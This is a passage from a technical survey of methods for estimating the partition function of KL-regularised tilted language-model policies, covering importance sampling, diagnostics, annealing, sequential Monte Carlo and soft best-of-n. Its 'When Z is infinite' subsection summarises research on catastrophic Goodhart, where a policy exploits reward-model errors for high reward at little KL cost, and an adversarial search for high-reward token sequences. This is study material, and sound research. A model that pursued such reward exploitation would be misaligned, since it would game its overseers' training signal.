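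Var(w)/Z² = E_{π_ref}[(π*/π_ref)²] − 1 = χ²(π*‖π_ref).

For a single draw from the reference policy, the variance of exp(r/β) divided by its squared mean equals the χ² divergence of the tilted distribution from the reference policy. Estimating the partition function Z(β) with a relative root-mean-square error of ε therefore takes n = χ²/ε² draws. The χ² divergence also equals Z(β/2)/Z(β)² − 1, so the accuracy of an estimate at β depends on the partition function at β/2, which is even harder to estimate because the tilt is twice as strong.

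*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) derives the same expression but argues that it is too demanding to be a necessary condition, because the mean squared error can be infinite while the actual error is small with overwhelming probability.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, ask instead how many draws make the estimate accurate in a typical run. Their answer is about exp(L), where L = KL(π*‖π_ref). Let ℓ(y) = log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), whose average under π* is L. If n = exp(L + t) for some t ≥ 0, then

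E|Ẑ/Z − 1| ≤ e^{−t/4} + 2 √P_{π*}(ℓ > L + t/2).

If n = exp(L − t), the probability that Ẑ is at least half of Z is at most e^{−t/2} + 2 P_{π*}(ℓ ≤ L − t/2). Both bounds are informative when ℓ is usually close to its mean under the tilted distribution. If its typical deviation from that mean is s, the required log n is L plus or minus a few multiples of s.

Sanz-Alonso gives an intuition for why exp(L) samples are necessary. Importance sampling represents π* by putting unequal weights on n draws from π_ref. If the weights sum to one, their KL divergence from equal weights is at most log n, which they reach when one draw has all the weight. If the KL divergence of π* from π_ref is more than log n nats, no weighting of the n draws can match it.

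The inequality exp(KL) ≤ 1 + χ² always holds, so the variance criterion never requires substantially fewer draws than the KL criterion. The two quantities are close in the three-response example at β = 0.2, where exp(KL) is 68 and χ² is 87. They are far apart in an example from Chatterjee and Diaconis, who reweight 100 fair coin flips to look like flips of a coin with a 70% chance of heads. This is a tilted distribution with a reward of 1 per head and β ≈ 1.18, and it has an exp(KL) of about 3,700 and a χ² of about 2.8 million.

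The two criteria give different sample sizes when the second moment of the weights comes from much rarer responses than Z does. They agree when the weights are nearly constant over the responses that contribute most to both quantities, as with 0/1 rewards and small β. They can also agree in less simple cases. In *Beyond exponential tilting*, Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) apply both criteria to estimates of rare-event probabilities in systems with small random noise. They find that, as the noise shrinks, the sample sizes required under the two criteria change at the same rate.

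### Gaussian rewards

Suppose that rewards under the reference policy have a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Then Z = exp(σ²/2β²), and under π* the rewards are again normal, with the same standard deviation and mean σ²/β. The KL divergence is σ²/2β², and χ² = exp(σ²/β²) − 1. Everything depends on the ratio σ/β:

| σ/β | KL(π*‖π_ref), nats | exp(KL) | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
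| 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 7.4 | 54 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 90 | 8,100 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 270,000 | 7.2 × 10^10 |
| 10 | 50 | 5.2 × 10^21 | 2.7 × 10^43 |

The last row has unit variance and β = 0.1, where Z = e^50. Matrenok and colleagues use this case to argue that estimating Z directly is hopeless. They calculate that log Ẑ has standard deviation √((e^{σ²/β²} − 1)/n), so a reasonable signal-to-noise ratio requires about e^100 samples per prompt, which they put at roughly 10^40 (it is nearer 3 × 10^43). Their sample requirement is the variance criterion with a relative error of one. As they point out, the formula applies only when n is much larger than e^{σ²/β²}, so it can't be used to predict the error with fewer samples.

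Far fewer samples are usually enough for an accurate estimate. Most of Z comes from rewards near 10, where the product of the normal density and the exponential weight peaks. Most of the second moment comes from rewards near 20, which have a probability of about 10^−89, so a batch can give an excellent estimate of Z without containing any response with a reward that high.

The KL figure of 5 × 10^21 draws is only a rough threshold, because ℓ has a standard deviation of 10 nats under π* in this case. With that many draws, the highest reward is typically about 9.7 and the estimate is around 40% of Z. This underestimates β log Z, whose true value is 5, by about 0.09. To come within a few per cent of Z, the batch has to include rewards up to about 12, which takes about 6 × 10^32 draws.

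Matrenok and colleagues are right about the practical conclusion under either criterion. With 1,000 draws, the highest reward is usually near 3.2, and β log Ẑ is about 2.6 instead of 5. But the table shows that their argument depends on the reward scale. Reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 5,400 draws if the reward's standard deviation is only twice β, and about 170 if it equals β.

### Bounded rewards and pass rates

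If no reward exceeds r_max, then w² ≤ exp(r_max/β)·w for every response. Taking averages and dividing by Z² gives

χ² ≤ exp(r_max/β)/Z − 1.

When some response attains r_max, the first term on the right is the largest value of π*/π_ref, which is the coverage coefficient of Foster and colleagues. Dividing this coefficient by ε² therefore gives a number of draws that guarantees a relative root-mean-square error of at most ε.

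We can also bound χ² without knowing Z. If rewards span a range of at most Δ, then χ² ≤ (e^{Δ/β} − 1)²/(4e^{Δ/β}), whatever their distribution. For a range of 1 and β = 0.5, the bound is 1.38, so the eight responses of Brantley and colleagues give a relative standard error of at most 42%, or about 0.2 in β log Z. At β = 0.1, the bound on χ² rises to about 5,500.

With 0/1 rewards, the estimator depends only on the observed pass rate p̂. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, put p̂ into the exact pass-rate formula for Z, which gives the same number as averaging the weights. The relative variance is

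χ² = p(1 − p)(e^{1/β} − 1)² / (1 + p(e^{1/β} − 1))².

As β shrinks, this approaches (1 − p)/p, and exp(KL) approaches 1/p. Shu and colleagues likewise conclude that a strongly tilted target requires on the order of 1/p reference samples. The chance that n draws contain no correct response is (1 − p)^n, so a 95% chance of at least one correct response requires about 3/p draws.

When β is small, finding one correct response matters much more than measuring p precisely. With p = 0.1 and β = 0.001, β log Z is 0.998. If a batch of eight contains any correct response, the estimate β log Ẑ is between 0.998 and 1. If it contains none, which happens 43% of the time, the estimate is 0. At β = 0.5 the true value is 0.247, so a batch with no correct response underestimates it by 0.247 rather than by almost 1.

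Brantley and colleagues train with β = 0.001 but use a larger β to get a smoother estimate, so they are not estimating the β log Z of their training objective. Their theoretical guarantee assumes that the pass rate is bounded away from zero, and an optional step in their algorithm removes prompts on which every sampled response was wrong.

### A batch of 16

The three-response example at β = 0.2 shows how an unbiased estimate behaves when the batch is too small. The weights of A, B and C are 1, 148 and 22,026, and the true Z is 234.5. C has probability 0.01 under the reference policy.

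| Copies of C among 16 draws | Share of batches | Average Ẑ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.1% | 14.4 |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1,390 |
| 2 or more | 1.1% | 2,830 |

Weighted by the shares, these averages do come to 234.5, but no batch of 16 can produce an estimate between 149 and 1,377. A single run will probably give an estimate that is too small by a factor of about 16, and otherwise one that is about six times too large. The average of β log Ẑ over batches is about 0.59, while β log Z is 1.092.

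With 68 draws, the number from the KL criterion, half of all batches still miss C. With 300 draws, 5% do.

Missing C also limits how good the trained policy can be. Shu and colleagues consider training on a fixed set S of sampled responses and show that the best policy restricted to S falls short of the optimal objective by exactly β log(1/π*(S|x)). Without C, S covers 6.1% of the tilted distribution, so the shortfall is 0.2 × log(1/0.061) ≈ 0.56. Neither knowing Z exactly nor making more passes over the same data would change this.

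### Diagnostics

The normalised weight λ_i is the i-th weight divided by the sum of the weights in the batch. Z cancels in this division, so all of the following statistics can be computed without knowing Z.

- Effective sample size, 1/Σλ_i². It is n when all weights are equal and close to 1 when a single draw dominates.
- Largest share, max λ_i. Chatterjee and Diaconis recommend its average over repeated batches, and suggest accepting n when that average is below a threshold such as 0.01. Since the largest share is at least 1/n, batches of 100 or fewer can never pass this particular threshold.
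- Entropy-based KL estimate, D̂ = Σλ_i log(nλ_i) = log n − H(λ), where H(λ) is the entropy of the normalised weights. It estimates KL(π*‖π_ref) and lies between 0 and log n.

Sanz-Alonso proposes n/exp(D̂) as an alternative effective sample size for cases in which the weights have infinite variance.

Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, prove that the expected value of D̂ exceeds the true KL divergence by less than log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. The bound holds at every sample size whenever the true divergence is finite, and it requires no limit on the weights or their higher moments. Based on a numerical search, they suspect the largest possible excess is nearer 0.15 nats. They apply the result to soft best-of-n sampling, which picks one response from a batch with probabilities λ_i.

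This bound makes a high D̂ useful as a warning. If D̂ averages 6 nats over many batches, the true divergence is above 5.3 nats, and the KL criterion requires at least 200 draws. A low D̂ doesn't show that the divergence is small, because D̂ can't exceed log n. With 16 draws, D̂ is at most 2.77 nats, while the true divergence in the example is 4.22.

The sample variance of the weights is the most familiar diagnostic, but Chatterjee and Diaconis advise against relying on it. They prove that, for any tolerance, the estimated variance will probably fall below it by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance and not on the two distributions. A valid test would need more samples on harder problems. The proof is conceptual, since the sample size it gives for a tolerance of 0.1 is about 2 × 10^303, but the problem also appears at ordinary sample sizes. In their coin example, the estimated standard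 deviation stays fairly small from one draw to a million, while the actual error is often much larger. A small estimated variance is necessary for convergence but not sufficient. They suspect, but have not proved, that self-normalised versions of the diagnostic, which include effective sample size, have the same defect.

They have more confidence in the largest share. Below the required sample size, the sum of the weights is usually of the same order as its largest term, so the share stays well above zero. They justify this for a class of Gibbs distributions under some conditions. In the coin example, the largest share does detect the lack of convergence.

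All of these diagnostics can fail together, because they use only the weights in the batch. Here are three possible batches from the example at β = 0.2:

| Batch | Chance | Ẑ (true Z = 234.5) | Effective sample size | Largest share | D̂ (true KL = 4.22) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 A | 18.5% | 1 | 16 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 15 A, 1 B | 29.6% | 10.2 | 1.2 | 0.91 | 2.22 |
| 15 A, 1 C | 3.3% | 1,378 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 2.77 |

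The estimate is by far the worst in the batch with perfect readings and closest to the truth in the batch with the worst readings. With 0/1 rewards, the readings are perfect on every prompt where all the samples are wrong, because all the weights equal 1, which makes the sample variance zero and the effective sample size n.

Chatterjee and Diaconis give a counterexample of this type to their own diagnostic. In the terms used here, the reference policy chooses uniformly among N responses, one with reward 1 and the rest with reward 0, and β is set so that e^{1/β} = N + 1. The response with reward 1 has about half of the tilted probability, and Z = 2. For a million responses, β is about 0.072. A batch of 10,000 samples almost always misses the response with reward 1, which gives Ẑ = 1 and a largest share of 0.0001. The estimate becomes reliable only when n is well above a million.

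Only information from outside the batch can protect against missed high-reward responses. A known maximum reward is enough for a crude interval. With 95% confidence, the responses that score higher than everything in the batch have a total reference probability of at most about 3/n, so they contribute at most (3/n)·exp(r_max/β) to Z. If 300 draws with 0/1 rewards are all wrong, the pass rate is probably below 1%, which puts β log Z between 0 and 0.54 at β = 0.1. Reporting only the point estimate of 0 and the perfect effective sample size would leave out this uncertainty.

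### When Z is infinite

So far Z has been finite, so more samples would eventually give the right answer, but Z can be infinite if rewards have no upper limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies rewards with heavy tails, meaning that e^{ts}·P(r > s) grows without limit as s increases, for every t > 0. For any s, the responses with rewards above s contribute at least e^{s/β}·P(r > s) to Z. If the tail is heavy, this lower bound grows without limit as s increases, so Z is infinite at every β and the tilted distribution doesn't exist, even though any finite batch of samples gives a finite Ẑ.

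β log Z is the highest achievable value of the regularised objective, so if Z is infinite, policies can score arbitrarily high on that objective. Kwa and colleagues prove the stronger result that some policies have arbitrarily high mean reward and a KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily close to zero.

Kwa and colleagues construct a policy by moving a small amount of probability far into the tail of the reward distribution. Suppose P(r > s) = s^−3 for s ≥ 1. Raising the probability of rewards above a million from 10^−18 to 10^−5 increases the mean reward by at least 10. The KL divergence is about 10^−5 × log(10^13), or 0.0003 nats. If the extreme rewards come from errors in the reward model, the new policy is hardly any more useful than the old one. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.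 Training will not necessarily find such a policy, and they think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence would both grow without limit.

Even with lighter tails, Z or the variance of the weights can be infinite when β is small. If rewards have an exponential distribution with mean 1, which is not heavy-tailed under this definition, Z is finite only for β > 1 and the variance of the weights only for β > 2. At β = 1.5, Z is 3 and exp(KL) is about 2.5, but χ² is infinite, so the KL criterion still applies but the variance criterion and the bias formula do not.

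With a length limit, rewards are bounded and Z is always finite. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this. They treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range. Z may then be far too large to estimate from samples.

They tested two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha, and found their rewards consistent with light tails. On 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat, Starling's rewards looked approximately normal. Its rewards on 30,000 sequences of random tokens were ambiguous.

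They also searched for adversarial token sequences with high Starling rewards. The best had a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary outputs, but its log-probability under the base model was about −1,340. Producing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the mean reward by only about 0.02. The sequence would contribute noticeably to Z only if β were below about 0.0014.

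These results are reassuring about extreme failures, but they don't show that Z is easy to estimate. A sample of 16,000 rewards shows a normal tail only out to about four standard deviations, but at β = 0.1 with unit variance, Z depends on rewards about ten standard deviations above the mean.

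## Reducing the error with better proposals, annealing and sequential Monte Carlo

Reference sampling fails when most of Z(x) comes from responses that the reference policy rarely generates. Apart from drawing more samples, there are three remedies: sampling from a different distribution, strengthening the tilt in stages, or selecting among partial responses while the model is still generating them.

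### Sampling from another proposal

Let q(y|x) be a distribution that we can sample from and whose probabilities we can compute, such as a fine-tuned copy of the model. Draw responses from q and give each the importance weight

w(y) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / q(y|x).

The expected value of w under q is Z(x), so the mean weight of a batch drawn from q is an unbiased estimate of Z(x). With q = π_ref, the weight is exp(r/β), as before. The relative variance of one weight is χ²(π*‖q), and the KL criterion requires about exp(KL(π*‖q)) draws.

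The ideal proposal is π* itself. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) points out that every weight then equals Z(x), so the variance is zero and one draw gives the exact answer. We can't use π* directly, because computing its probabilities requires Z(x), but a rough approximation helps a lot. In the three-response example at β = 0.2, picking A, B or C uniformly lowers χ² from 87 to 1.7 and the relative standard error with 16 draws from 233% to 32%.

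The proposal q must give positive probability to every response that has positive probability under π*. If it leaves some out, the estimate converges to Z times the share of π* that q covers. A proposal that picks only A or B gives 14.3 instead of 234.5, however large the batch. Top-p sampling from a fine-tuned model breaks this condition, and a policy that gives some good responses almost no probability nearly breaks it. One safeguard is to draw from the reference policy a tenth of the time and use the mixture's probability in the denominator of each weight. No weight can then exceed ten times exp(r/β).

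### Annealing

Write s for the strength of the tilt, so that s = 0 is the reference policy and s = 1/β is the target. Let π_s be the tilted distribution at strength s and Z_s its partition function. Differentiating log Z_s gives

d log Z_s / ds = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) r(x,y) exp(s·r(x,y)) / Z_s = E_{π_s}[r(x,y)].

Since log Z_0 = 0, integrating gives

log Z(x) = ∫ from 0 to 1/β of E_{π_s}[r(x,y)] ds.

So β log Z is the average of the tilted policies' mean rewards over all strengths from 0 to 1/β. We can therefore estimate log Z by sampling from a few of these policies and using their mean rewards, with no exponentials. In the three-response example, the mean rewards at s = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are 0.11, 0.322, 0.832, 1.465, 1.812 and 1.935. The trapezoid rule gives log Z ≈ 5.453, compared with the true value of 5.458 at β = 0.2. The mean reward never falls as s rises, because its derivative is the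 variance of the reward under π_s. The sum of the first five values is therefore a lower bound on log Z (4.54), and the sum of the last five is an upper bound (6.37).

The difficulty is sampling from the intermediate policies. Annealed importance sampling, which Radford Neal published in 2001, gets by with approximate samples and still gives an unbiased estimate of Z:

1. Choose strengths 0 = s_0 < s_1 < … < s_K = 1/β.
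2. Draw a response y_0 from the reference policy and set its weight to 1.
3. For k = 1, …, K, multiply the weight by exp((s_k − s_{k−1})·r(x, y_{k−1})). Then, unless k = K, change y_{k−1} into y_k with a random step that leaves π_{s_k} unchanged, such as a Metropolis step.
4. Repeat with independent starting responses and average the final weights.

The case K = 2 shows why the estimate is unbiased. After the first multiplication, the weighted distribution of y_0 is π_ref exp(s_1 r), which equals Z_{s_1} π_{s_1}. The random step preserves π_{s_1}, so y_1 has the same weighted distribution. The second multiplication turns it into π_ref exp(s_2 r), whose sum is Z_{s_2}. This holds even if the random steps have not converged. Poor steps increase the variance of the estimate of Z but do not bias it.

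Well-chosen steps can require far fewer draws. For normally distributed rewards with unit variance and β = 0.1, reference sampling needed about 6 × 10^32 draws to come within a few per cent of Z. If the strength instead rises from 0 to 10 in ten equal stages, each stage has χ² = e − 1 ≈ 1.7. With independent exact samples at every stage, about 17,000 draws in total then give a relative error of 10%.

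Those exact samples are a big assumption, because at s = 9 the typical reward is 9. If each random step proposes a fresh response from the reference policy, the chain finds such rewards no sooner than plain sampling does. Annealing helps when small revisions to a response can raise its reward gradually. It helps little with 0/1 rewards, because changing s only moves probability between the correct and incorrect responses as groups, and the intermediate policies contain no information about which wrong answers are close to a right one.

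### Sequential Monte Carlo over tokens

Sequential Monte Carlo divides the work by position in the text instead of by strength of tilt. It maintains n partial responses, called particles, and needs an approximation V(y_≤t) to the prefix value, the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's completions. Set V to 1 for the empty prefix and to exp(r/β) exactly for complete responses. Then, for each position t:

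1. Extend every particle by one token drawn from a proposal q(y_t|x, y_<t).
2. Give each particle the weight w_t = [π_ref(y_t|x, y_<t) / q(y_t|x, y_<t)] · [V(y_≤t) / V(y_<t)].
3. Draw n particles from the current n, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to the weights. Promising prefixes multiply and poor ones disappear.

The estimate is the product of the average weights,

Ẑ = Π_{t=1}^{T} (1/n) Σ_i w_t^{(i)}.

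Each average estimates the ratio between the normalising constants of two successive intermediate targets π_ref(y_≤t|x) V(y_≤t), and the intermediate constants cancel in the product. Zhao and colleagues prove that Ẑ is unbiased for any positive V, by treating the whole run as a single importance sample in a larger space. Poor prefix values can therefore increase the variance of Ẑ but don't bias it. This guarantee applies only to the estimate of Z, and *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that at finite n the weighted samples still give a biased approximation of the target distribution.

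Resampling at every position is optional. Many implementations resample only when the effective sample size drops, and multiply up the weights in between.

In the three-response example, suppose again that B and C share a first token, which the reference policy writes 10% of the time, and that it then continues to C 10% of the time. With 16 ordinary draws at β = 0.2, 85% of batches miss C. Sequential Monte Carlo instead runs 16 particles with reference proposals and exact prefix values, which are 1 for A's token and about 2,336 for the shared one. If any particle starts with the shared token, resampling copies it into nearly every slot, so most of the 16 particles can continue to C. Only about 34% of runs miss C, for the same number of generated tokens, because sequential Monte Carlo replaces one event of probability 1/100 with two of probability 1/10.

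Exact prefix values eliminate the variance if the proposal uses them too. If q is the exact tilted next-token distribution, the weight is Z(x) at the first token and 1 at every later token, so every run returns Z(x) exactly, even with one particle.

With approximate values, Zhao and colleagues recommend the analogous proposal, proportional to π_ref(y_t|x, y_<t) V(y_≤t). The weight then becomes

w_t = Σ_a π_ref(a|x, y_<t) V(y_<t, a) / V(y_<t),

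where a runs over the vocabulary. It no longer depends on which token the particle drew. It depends only on whether V at the prefix agrees with the average of V one token later.

Zhao and colleagues tested both proposals on a rare event, a ten-token story that a classifier rates more than 99% likely to be toxic. Sampling from the reference model alone generally found no such stories. Proposing tokens from the reference model and resampling with learned prefix values gave tight estimates of log Z with enough particles, but the value-based proposal needed orders of magnitude fewer. Resampling made no visible difference with the value-based proposal.

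### Obtaining prefix values

The direct method is to sample completions of each prefix and average exp(r/β) over them. This is unbiased but takes a lot of computation. With 16 particles, responses of 1,000 tokens, and eight completions per particle after every hundredth token, the completions come to 576,000 tokens, enough for 576 additional whole responses. *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) reports the same trade-off in protein generation: more completions per step raised the reward but increased running time in proportion.

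The usual alternative is a network that predicts the prefix value in one pass. The simplest way to train it is to regress V on exp(r/β) for reference completions, because the conditional average minimises squared error. At small β the targets vary by many orders of magnitude, so some implementations use logarithms. *LatticeSMC* (2026), which studies dance and music generators, trains its network on the logarithm of an eight-completion average, with a standard error of about 0.5 nats. Such a target is biased low, for the same reason that log Ẑ is.

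Soft Bellman regression avoids long completions. A prefix's value is the average of the values one token later, so

log Z(x, y_≤t) = log Σ_a π_ref(a|x, y_≤t) Z(x, y_≤t, a).

The loss replaces the true prefix value with the network's V and penalises the squared difference between the two sides, holding the right side fixed as a target. At the last token it fits log V to r/β. Multiplying both sides by β gives the standard recursion for soft values in reinforcement learning. The training prefixes can come from any distribution.

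Zhao and colleagues introduce contrastive learning, in which the network defines a distribution over prefixes at each position, proportional to π_ref(y_≤t|x) V(y_≤t). Training minimises the KL divergence of the true tilted distribution of prefixes from this one. The update raises log V on prefixes of responses from π* and lowers it on prefixes drawn from the network's own distribution. Prefixes of π* come from exact samples where those are available, and otherwise from complete responses weighted by exp(r/β). The method determines V only up to a constant factor at each position, but these factors cancel in Ẑ.

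Some quantities can be mistaken for prefix values. A reward model trained on whole responses does not average over completions when applied to a partial one. The mean reward of the completions is too low. For the shared token in the example, it is 1.1, while β log Z(x, y_≤t) is 1.55 at β = 0.2. The scores inside a learned proposal are also unsuitable, because multiplying all scores after a given prefix by the same factor leaves the next-token probabilities unchanged but distorts comparisons between prefixes. Zhao and colleagues found that resampling with such scores could do worse than not resampling.

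### How errors grow with length

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how small errors in V add up when a sampler draws each token in proportion to π_ref · V. In its first example, the reference policy writes a, b and c uniformly, and the target excludes any string containing c. The approximate value is correct except after every a, where it is too high by a factor of 1 + ε. The sampler then writes a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) instead of 1/2. Its total variation distance from the target, the largest difference in the probability of any event, grows in proportion to ε√T until it nears its maximum of 1. With ε = 0.1 and 1,000 letters, the distance is about 0.55.

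In the second example, the values are correct but arrive one token late, so V gives no guidance about the current token and the sampler reproduces the reference policy exactly.

Errors do not compound in this way if V is the exact prefix value for some other reward, but nothing ensures that a separately trained network meets that condition. A low validation loss is not enough either, since Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee good samples when all that is known about V is that the mean squared error in β log V is small.

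The VGB sampler can correct for errors in V by deleting tokens. From a given prefix, it either adds a token, with probability proportional to π_ref for that token times V at the extended prefix, or removes the last token, with probability proportional to V at the current prefix. If V is exact, adding and removing are equally likely. If V is too high at the current prefix relative to its extensions, the sampler is more likely to remove a token than to add one. If V is always within a constant factor of the true value and the final rewards are exact, the distribution of completed responses converges to π*. Each attempt takes roughly T² steps and may end before reaching a complete response.

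On a Python test-generation task with Qwen-2.5-0.5B, VGB's error in the distribution of output lengths was 69.8, against 92.2 for token-by-token sampling, a difference of about two standard errors. The two methods produced nearly the same share of distinct outputs. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that the gains largely require more computation.

*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) analyses sequential Monte Carlo in terms of the Bellman error, the largest factor 1 + ε by which V at a prefix can differ from the average of V one step later. The weight formula for the value-based proposal then implies that every weight after the first token lies between 1/(1 + ε) and 1 + ε, provided the last step also uses exact rewards. Over T steps, these factors can multiply to (1 + ε)^T. For 1,000 steps, that is about 21,000 at ε = 0.01 and 2.7 at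 ε = 0.001.

Zhu and Lu prove that with reference proposals,

n ≥ L⁶ T (1 + ε)^{6(T−1)} / (2δ)

particles bring the output within total variation distance δ of the target, where L bounds the ratio of V between successive prefixes. If ε is at most of order 1/T, the exponential factor stays bounded and the total cost is polynomial in T. They also prove that, in the worst case, any sampler restricted to next-step draws and queries to V needs time of order (1 + ε)^{2T/3} to get within distance 1/3. A constant error per step is therefore fatal for long responses.

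This does not contradict the guarantee for VGB, which assumes that V is within a constant factor of the true prefix value everywhere. A constant Bellman error does not ensure this, because the total discrepancy can grow exponentially with the number of remaining steps.

Zhu and Lu define a step as a sentence, which makes T much smaller than the number of tokens. Even so, with 20 steps, L = 2, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives about 1.7 million particles. The result is useful for understanding how the computation scales, but it is a poor guide to how many particles to run.

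### Bounds from above and below

log Ẑ is too low on average, so ordinary runs give a lower bound on log Z. Zhao and colleagues obtain an upper bound by adding one exact sample from π*.

The case of a single particle without resampling shows why this works. For any proposal q, the definition of the weight gives

E_q[log w] = log Z(x) − KL(q‖π*),

E_{π*}[log w] = log Z(x) + KL(π*‖q).

Averaging the same quantity over the proposal gives a lower bound on log Z, and averaging it over the target gives an upper bound. With n particles, the upper-bound run includes the exact sample as one particle and keeps it through every resampling step, while the other n − 1 particles evolve as usual. Both bounds approach log Z as n grows. The gap between them is also an upper bound on the sum of the KL divergences, in both directions, between π* and the distribution of a response picked from an ordinary run.

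In the example at β = 0.2, with reference proposals and one draw, the lower and upper bounds on β log Z are 0.11 and 1.94, the mean rewards of the reference and tilted policies. With 16 draws they are about 0.59 and 1.42, and the true value is 1.092. The earlier diagnostics, such as effective sample size, were perfect for a batch of 16 A's even though it contained no C. The upper bound uses an exact sample from the tilted policy, which is C 94% of the time, so it usually exposes this problem.

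The main difficulty is getting exact samples. For some targets this is easy. If the task is to write a passage that fits before a given continuation, one can generate both together from the reference policy and treat the passage as an exact sample for that continuation. Otherwise the standard method is rejection sampling, where the number of draws needed is the coverage coefficient. This is about as many as a direct estimate of Z needs, and could be hundreds of thousands for the toxic stories. For a typical learned reward at small β, exact samples may be unavailable, leaving only the lower bound.

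### Measuring a trained policy's distance from the optimum

With log Z bracketed, we can put a number on any policy's distance from the optimum, β KL(q‖π*) = β log Z − J(q). Using the lower bound on log Z understates the distance and using the upper bound overstates it. The reverse divergence is

KL(π*‖q) = E_{π*}[r/β + log π_ref − log q] − log Z,

which requires samples from π*. Both directions are worth having. At β = 0.2, a policy that always answers C has KL(q‖π*) ≈ 0.063 nats, so its objective is nearly optimal. Its reverse divergence is infinite, because it never writes A or B.

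Zhao and colleagues compared trained policies with samplers built from learned prefix values on three tasks. The first two are generating toxic stories and one-star reviews, where the reward is the log of a classifier's probability and β = 1. The third is infilling, where the reward is the log-probability of a given continuation. Each cell shows KL(q‖π*) and then KL(π*‖q), in nats.

| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
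|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.37 / 14.07 |
| Distributional policy gradient (DPG) | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.27 / 4.90 |
| Contrastive prefix values | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.93 / 8.87 |
| Soft Bellman prefix values | 1.52 / 1.42 | 0.94 / 0.81 | 31.35 / 14.96 |

PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm traditionally used in RLHF, minimises KL(q‖π*), while DPG minimises KL(π*‖q). On toxic stories, each method achieves the lowest or nearly the lowest divergence in the direction it optimises. PPO still falls short of the best attainable objective by 0.98, a gap that can't be seen from its reward curve alone. On infilling, where exact samples require no extra computation, DPG achieves the lower divergence in both directions, though its policy is still 13 nats from the target.

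These experiments are small. A 33-million-parameter model generates the stories, which are at most 20 tokens long, and GPT-2 Medium generates the reviews. The rankings might change for reasoning models that write thousands of tokens, because errors in V can compound over a much longer output.

### When the extra machinery repays its cost

If the reward's standard deviation is at most about twice β, or the pass rate is at least 10%, a few thousand reference draws or fewer are usually enough. Otherwise, the easiest improvement is to sample from an existing fine-tuned policy, which requires only the two models' log-probabilities. Mixing in some reference draws protects against the policy missing responses that the reference model can produce.

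Learning prefix values is worthwhile when they will be reused. For the rare toxic stories, Zhao and colleagues trained with batches of 1,000 for 5,000 updates, or about five million short responses for one prompt. If one reference response in a few hundred thousand qualifies, the same number of plain draws from the reference model would have found a dozen or more, enough to estimate log Z to within about 0.3 nats. The training is therefore worthwhile for drawing many samples from the target, but not for a single estimate of Z. If the network generalised across prompts, the same training would serve many of them.

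The reward must also be partly predictable from the prefix. *LatticeSMC* measures this by generating several completions of each prefix and comparing the variation in reward between prefixes with the variation within them. For a beat-alignment reward in dance, the prefix accounted for at most 14% of the variance, so selecting among prefixes could achieve little. For a repetition reward, it accounted for 93%. The same check takes little compute for language models and is worth running before training a value network. For example, if a proof usually succeeds or fails at its last step, even exact prefix values will be nearly equal until then.

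Hand-designed values are a less demanding option for constraints where partial progress is visible. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) uses small language models to write sentences containing a chosen grammatical construction, and suggests rewarding partial sentences that already contain the construction's typical words. Poorly chosen scores raise the variance but don't change the target distribution, as long as they never rule out a prefix that could still satisfy the constraint.

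## Sampling from the tilted distribution without knowing the constant

An application that only has to return a response needs a draw from π*, but not the value of Z(x). The four procedures in this section produce such a draw, exactly or approximately, using ratios of importance weights in which Z cancels. In their basic forms, they need only samples from the reference policy and the rewards of those samples. But they can return only responses they have found, so obtaining a rare high-reward response can take many draws.

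### Soft best-of-n

The simplest procedure works on a single batch:

1. Draw n responses y_1, …, y_n independently from the reference policy.
2. Return response i with probability λ_i = exp(r_i/β) / Σ_j exp(r_j/β).

The ideal selection weight is π*/π_ref = exp(r/β)/Z, and Z cancels when we divide by the sum of the weights. Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, introduced the method and derived the exact distribution of its output:

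π_n(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) · E[1/Ẑ_y],

where Ẑ_y is the average weight in a batch made up of y and n − 1 fresh reference draws. The sampler therefore uses a noisy batch estimate in place of Z. A response with a very high reward raises its own Ẑ_y, so the procedure returns it less often than it should.

By Jensen's inequality, E[1/Ẑ_y] is at least 1/E[Ẑ_y]. Substituting this into the KL divergence and averaging over π* gives the bound of Verdun and colleagues:

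KL(π*‖π_n) ≤ log(1 + χ²(π*‖π_ref)/n).

In the three-response example at β = 0.2, χ² is about 87, so the bound for n = 16 is 1.86 nats. The actual divergence is 1.59 nats. Soft best-of-16 returns C 14.7% of the time, although C has probability 93.9% under π*. We would need about 830 draws to bring the bound below 0.1 nats.

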